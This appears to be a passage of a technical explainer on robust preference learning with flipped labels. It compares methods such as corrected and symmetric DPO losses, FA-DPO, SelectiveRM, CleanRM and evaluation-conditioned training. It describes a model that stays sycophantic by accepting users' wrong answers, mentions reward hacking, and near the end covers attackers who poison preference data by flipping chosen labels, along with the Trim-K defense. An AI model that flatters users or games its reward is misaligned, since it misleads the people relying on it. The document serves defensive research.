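When the Ramaphosa answer in the South African pair is two points ahead, the ordinary loss is 0.13 with the correct label and 2.13 with the flipped one. For a flip rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. If 80% of such pairs have the correct label, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, exactly the ordinary loss on clean labels. Without the correction, the average is 0.53.

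The correction strengthens each flipped pair's push toward the worse response from 0.88 to 1.21. It also strengthens each correct pair's push toward the better response from 0.12 to 0.45, and correct pairs are four times as common. The net push is 0.12 toward the better response, the same as with clean labels. Under ordinary DPO, the net push at this point would be toward the worse response, which is how random flips shrink large gaps.

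To test the method, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward and randomly flipped 40% of 10,000 training labels. The average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched training on clean labels. The correction also works for a separate reward model, where it raised the reward after reinforcement learning from 0.78 to 0.94.

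Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, found no such benefit when they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs, even though they gave the method the true flip rate. This may be because the correction is right only on average. At a flip rate of 40%, it multiplies the two losses by 3 and 2, so individual updates become much larger and their errors cancel only over many pairs. Ten thousand pairs may be enough to learn that positive reviews are better, but general helpfulness involves many more features and so may require more pairs.

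### Losses that don't need the flip rate

In practice, developers rarely know the flip rate. Symmetric losses, introduced earlier, avoid the problem. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + e^gap). At a gap of 2 it is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the flipped one, and the two always add up to 1. With random flips, the average becomes

average loss = (1 − 2ε) × loss on clean labels + ε

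The flips rescale the sigmoid loss and add a constant, so the same scores minimize it at any flip rate. It also limits the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model. When the model scores the better response 2 points above the other, a flipped label produces a gradient of size 0.10, compared with 0.88 under the ordinary loss.

The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's response to a reference response in the experiment by Nishimori and colleagues.

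| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Corrected, with the true flip rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss gave the best results. On UltraFeedback it led by 5 points with 40% of labels flipped, but it already led by 3 points with no added flips, so only part of the 5-point lead reflects better handling of the added errors. Its advantage was larger in a simpler test, where a reward model had to learn to prefer pictures of larger digits. With 40% of labels flipped, the model's accuracy was 69% with the sigmoid loss and 58% with the ordinary loss.

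The drawback of symmetric losses is that the learned scores show which response is better but not by how much. A 51% preference and a 99% preference both push the gap between the two scores toward infinity. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is still enough for a trained policy to improve on its starting point.

### Filtering out suspicious pairs

Random flips are also fairly easy to find individually, because no general rule predicts them and the model's loss on them tends to stay high. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of labels at random. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under an ordinary reward model, about 78% had flipped labels.

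A model that filters high-loss pairs out of its own training data can keep the labels that agree with its mistakes and then learn those mistakes more firmly. Zhang and colleagues therefore train two reward models together. From each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. Before each pass, Zhang and colleagues also sort the data from the pairs with the largest score gaps to those with the smallest, so that the two models learn at a similar pace.

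With 40% random flips in HH-RLHF, the two-model method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4% to 74.4%. A single model that filtered its own data reached 67.6%, less than the 71.5% from sorting the pairs without filtering any. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the two-model method gained only about 1 point over ordinary training, though errors in the test labels may hide some of the improvement.

### Why structured flips get past these repairs

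In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, 40% of the labels that originally favored the shorter response were flipped. All 2,000 flipped labels are among the 7,000 that now favor the longer response, and the 3,000 that still favor the shorter one are all correct.

A reward model trained on these labels learns a bonus for length, so it tends to assign low loss to the flipped labels and high loss to correct labels that favor the shorter response. If the model scored responses by length alone, a filter that removed the 30% of pairs with the highest loss would remove all 3,000 correct labels for the shorter response and keep every flip, raising the flip rate from 20% to 29%. The effect would be weaker in real reward models because they also use other features. A second model offers little protection, since it learns the same bonus from the same labels. RIME, the denoiser in the robot experiments,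 also usually did worse with structured flips than with random ones.

Correcting the loss for random flips can make a directional bias worse. The correction for a 20% flip rate moves every recorded preference further from 50%, so a tie that directional flips turned into 70–30 becomes 83–17. The bonus for length then grows from 0.85 to 1.61 points.

The correction does even more harm if the flips, still 20% of all labels, cover every medical prompt. An 88% preference then appears as 12%. Random flips at a 20% rate could never produce that figure, because even a response that should always lose would win a fifth of its comparisons. The corrected loss has no minimum here, so training keeps raising the wrong response's score.

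Symmetric losses can't remove a directional bias either. Nishimori and colleagues extend their guarantee to unequal flip rates, and their example is a rater who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's. In their noise model, though, the flip rate depends on whether the better response is listed first or second, and the proof averages over the two orders. If the order is random, averaging removes the bias of a rater who tends to click the first response, but not a preference for GPT-4's responses, which is the same in either order. They leave flips that depend on the content to future work.

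### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues built flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) on their model of flips. It treats each pair's flip probability as a logistic function of the responses' lengths, their predictability to the policy, and the gap between the policy's implicit scores for them. After a warm-up phase, training alternates between updating the policy and updating the flip estimates.

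The method can work even when every label in one group of pairs is wrong, such as pairs with very long responses. If the policy has learned from the unaffected pairs what makes a good response, its preferences will repeatedly disagree with the labels in that group. The estimated flip probability for those pairs then rises above one half, and training reverses their labels.

Xu and colleagues tested this with artificial flips. They applied a randomly chosen logistic function to the same kinds of features and flipped the label of every pair that scored above a cut-off, so some regions of the data had only wrong labels and the rest had none. FA-DPO could use only the length features to find the flipped labels. The table shows the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on clean UltraFeedback pairs.

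| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Corrected for random flips | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely fell as the flip rate rose, but at a 40% flip rate the correction for random flips did worse than no correction. FA-DPO had a similar advantage at that rate with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reaching 78.9% accuracy compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO.

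These tests gave FA-DPO an advantage because the flips followed the type of formula it fits. The method's flip estimates are also reliable only once the policy is mostly right. The proof that the estimates converge assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences. In a test on another dataset with 20% flips, skipping the warm-up lowered accuracy from at least 97% to 77–85%.

FA-DPO's features also can't represent a bias toward the longer response. In the length example, it could at best estimate a 20% flip rate for pairs that differ in length. It would then turn 70–30 into 83–17, just as the correction for random flips does.

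### Comparing labels with similar examples

SelectiveRM, the optimal-transport method from Pan and colleagues, assumes that correct labels agree with the reward model's predictions for similar responses more often than wrong labels do. It works with single responses rated good or bad, not with pairs. It uses optimal transport to match the recorded ratings with the reward model's predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch is greater if the two responses differ in meaning or the rating disagrees with the prediction. The method matches only a set share of the ratings, such as 80% if the developer expects 20% to be wrong. The ratings that fit worst stay unmatched and have no effect on training.

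With artificial flips, SelectiveRM reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues caution that it may fail when an adversary makes wrong labels resemble a systematic pattern in clean data. Raters who share a bias could cause the same failure. If they rate most long, vague answers as good, SelectiveRM is likely to drop a correct "bad" rating for one of them because it doesn't match the other ratings.

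Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that flip rates that vary from response to response generally can't be determined from noisy ratings alone. Their method therefore adds a small set of trusted ratings, equal to 5% of the training data in their experiments. For each response, it estimates the chance that a good rating was recorded as bad and the chance of the opposite error. It uses these rates to undo the flips on average, compares the result with the trusted ratings of similar responses, and adjusts the rates until the two agree as closely as possible. The reward model then trains on a loss corrected with each response's own pair of rates.

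This works only if the two rates add up to less than 1 for every response and the trusted ratings cover the kinds of response that raters make mistakes on. In the experiments, the flip probability depended on another reward model's score for the response. The table shows how much of the variation in clean test ratings each reward model explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

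| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss with one flip rate for all | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating separate rates for each response helped much more than using a single rate. The trusted ratings gave CleanRM only a small lead over SelectiveRM, which uses none, but the lead was larger in policies trained against the reward models. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.67 with no correction, 0.73 with SelectiveRM and 0.79 with CleanRM.

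Neither method was tested on flips that favor a particular feature, such as length, the case where trusted ratings should matter most. Both would also need changes to work on preference pairs, and Pan and colleagues leave those changes to future work.

### What the labels can't reveal

All these methods except CleanRM depend on wrong labels conflicting with something else in the data, such as the model's predictions or the ratings of similar responses. A bias shared by every label creates no such conflict, so a 70–30 record in favor of longer responses is still equally consistent with a real preference and with directional flips.

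Making the reward model simpler doesn't solve this. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build each score from a small number of non-negative factors and push the weights on most factors toward zero. They report that this makes reward models harder to exploit and less dependent on superficial cues. Favoring few factors can remove features that help predict only a few labels, but a length bonus that explains a 70–30 record helps predict a great many, so simplicity alone gives no reason to remove it.

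Separating a shared bias from a real preference requires information from outside the votes.

| Source of information | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | The true preference on a sample of pairs | Errors on kinds of pair outside the sample |
| Rater identity | How biases differ between raters | The bias that all raters share |
| A declared attribute, such as length | Which feature to correct | How much that feature should count |
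| A description of the evaluator | How far to trust each judgment, and why | Biases that nobody has described |

A large bias takes few clean labels to detect if the developer knows where to look. Suppose the original raters split 70–30 in favor of longer responses on some kind of pair, while unbiased raters would split evenly. With 25 clean labels, the difference is two standard errors. If the original split were 52–48, reaching two standard errors would take 2,500 clean labels. The new raters, whether people or AI models, must not share the bias, or they will reproduce the original split.

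BA-DPO combines rater identity with a declared attribute, but the developer still has to choose a target for the attribute.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) leaves the faulty feedback as it is and tells the model about those faults by adding a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. At deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model saw in training, in the hope that the model has learned how its answers should change with the evaluator.

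In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point. Accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the simulated evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt stated. At deployment, the prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all.

The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions and 47.6% after training with shuffled ones. In six of nine runs, the model learned to follow the description, but in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

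This success is consistent with the limit on what labels can reveal, because the evaluators didn't all share the same bias. Those with a suggestibility below 1 gave more points for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it, so some of the feedback favored honesty. The descriptions helped the model identify that feedback.

The biases also differed in a second experiment, in which Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political responses written from progressive and conservative points of view. When the deployment prompt asked for an unbiased response, training with descriptions raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. But the original model scored 82.0% with the same instruction, so fine-tuning on the slanted data still made the model considerably less even-handed.

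Neither experiment used preference pairs. To apply the method to preference pairs, a developer would need raters with different biases and an accurate description of each rater's bias.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

An attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels will choose the flips that do the most damage. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) designed a defense that needs only an upper limit, K, on the number of flips. It uses their earlier result that one flip in log-linear DPO shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features. The size of this shift is the same whichever response the label favors, so a developer can calculate it for every pair before training.

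The paper's method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts. A softer version keeps these pairs but reduces their weight. Neither version uses the labels, so an attacker can't protect flipped pairs by making their labels look plausible.

Yang and colleagues tested the defense on 160,000 pairs from SHP, with 30% of the labels flipped. They used KL divergence to measure how far each trained policy's probabilities were from those of a policy trained on clean labels. A KL divergence of 0 means the two are identical. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest shifts, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the best case for Trim-K, since it removed exactly the pairs the attacker flipped.

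Trimming helped much less against an attack designed to steer the policy toward a chosen target. Adding Trim-K to a penalty for moving away from the starting weights reduced the distance from 0.130 to 0.118.

Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far any K flips can move the gradient from its clean value under Trim-K. The bound is the sum of the effect of flips that survive trimming and the bias from removing clean pairs. In its explicit form, it is at least as large as the largest shift that K flips could cause in ordinary DPO, so the theorem doesn't show that trimming reduces the shift. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

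The defense can bias training even if nobody attacks, because it removes the pairs whose responses differ most, which can be among the most informative. The upper bound on this bias grows in proportion to the share of pairs removed. In tests on three datasets, the versions with the added penalty stayed closer to clean training than ordinary DPO did when attackers flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defense could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee no longer holds if K is set too low, but setting K too high removes more clean data. Yang and colleagues call 30% a severe stress test, so a developer who expects a much smaller attack may do better without trimming.
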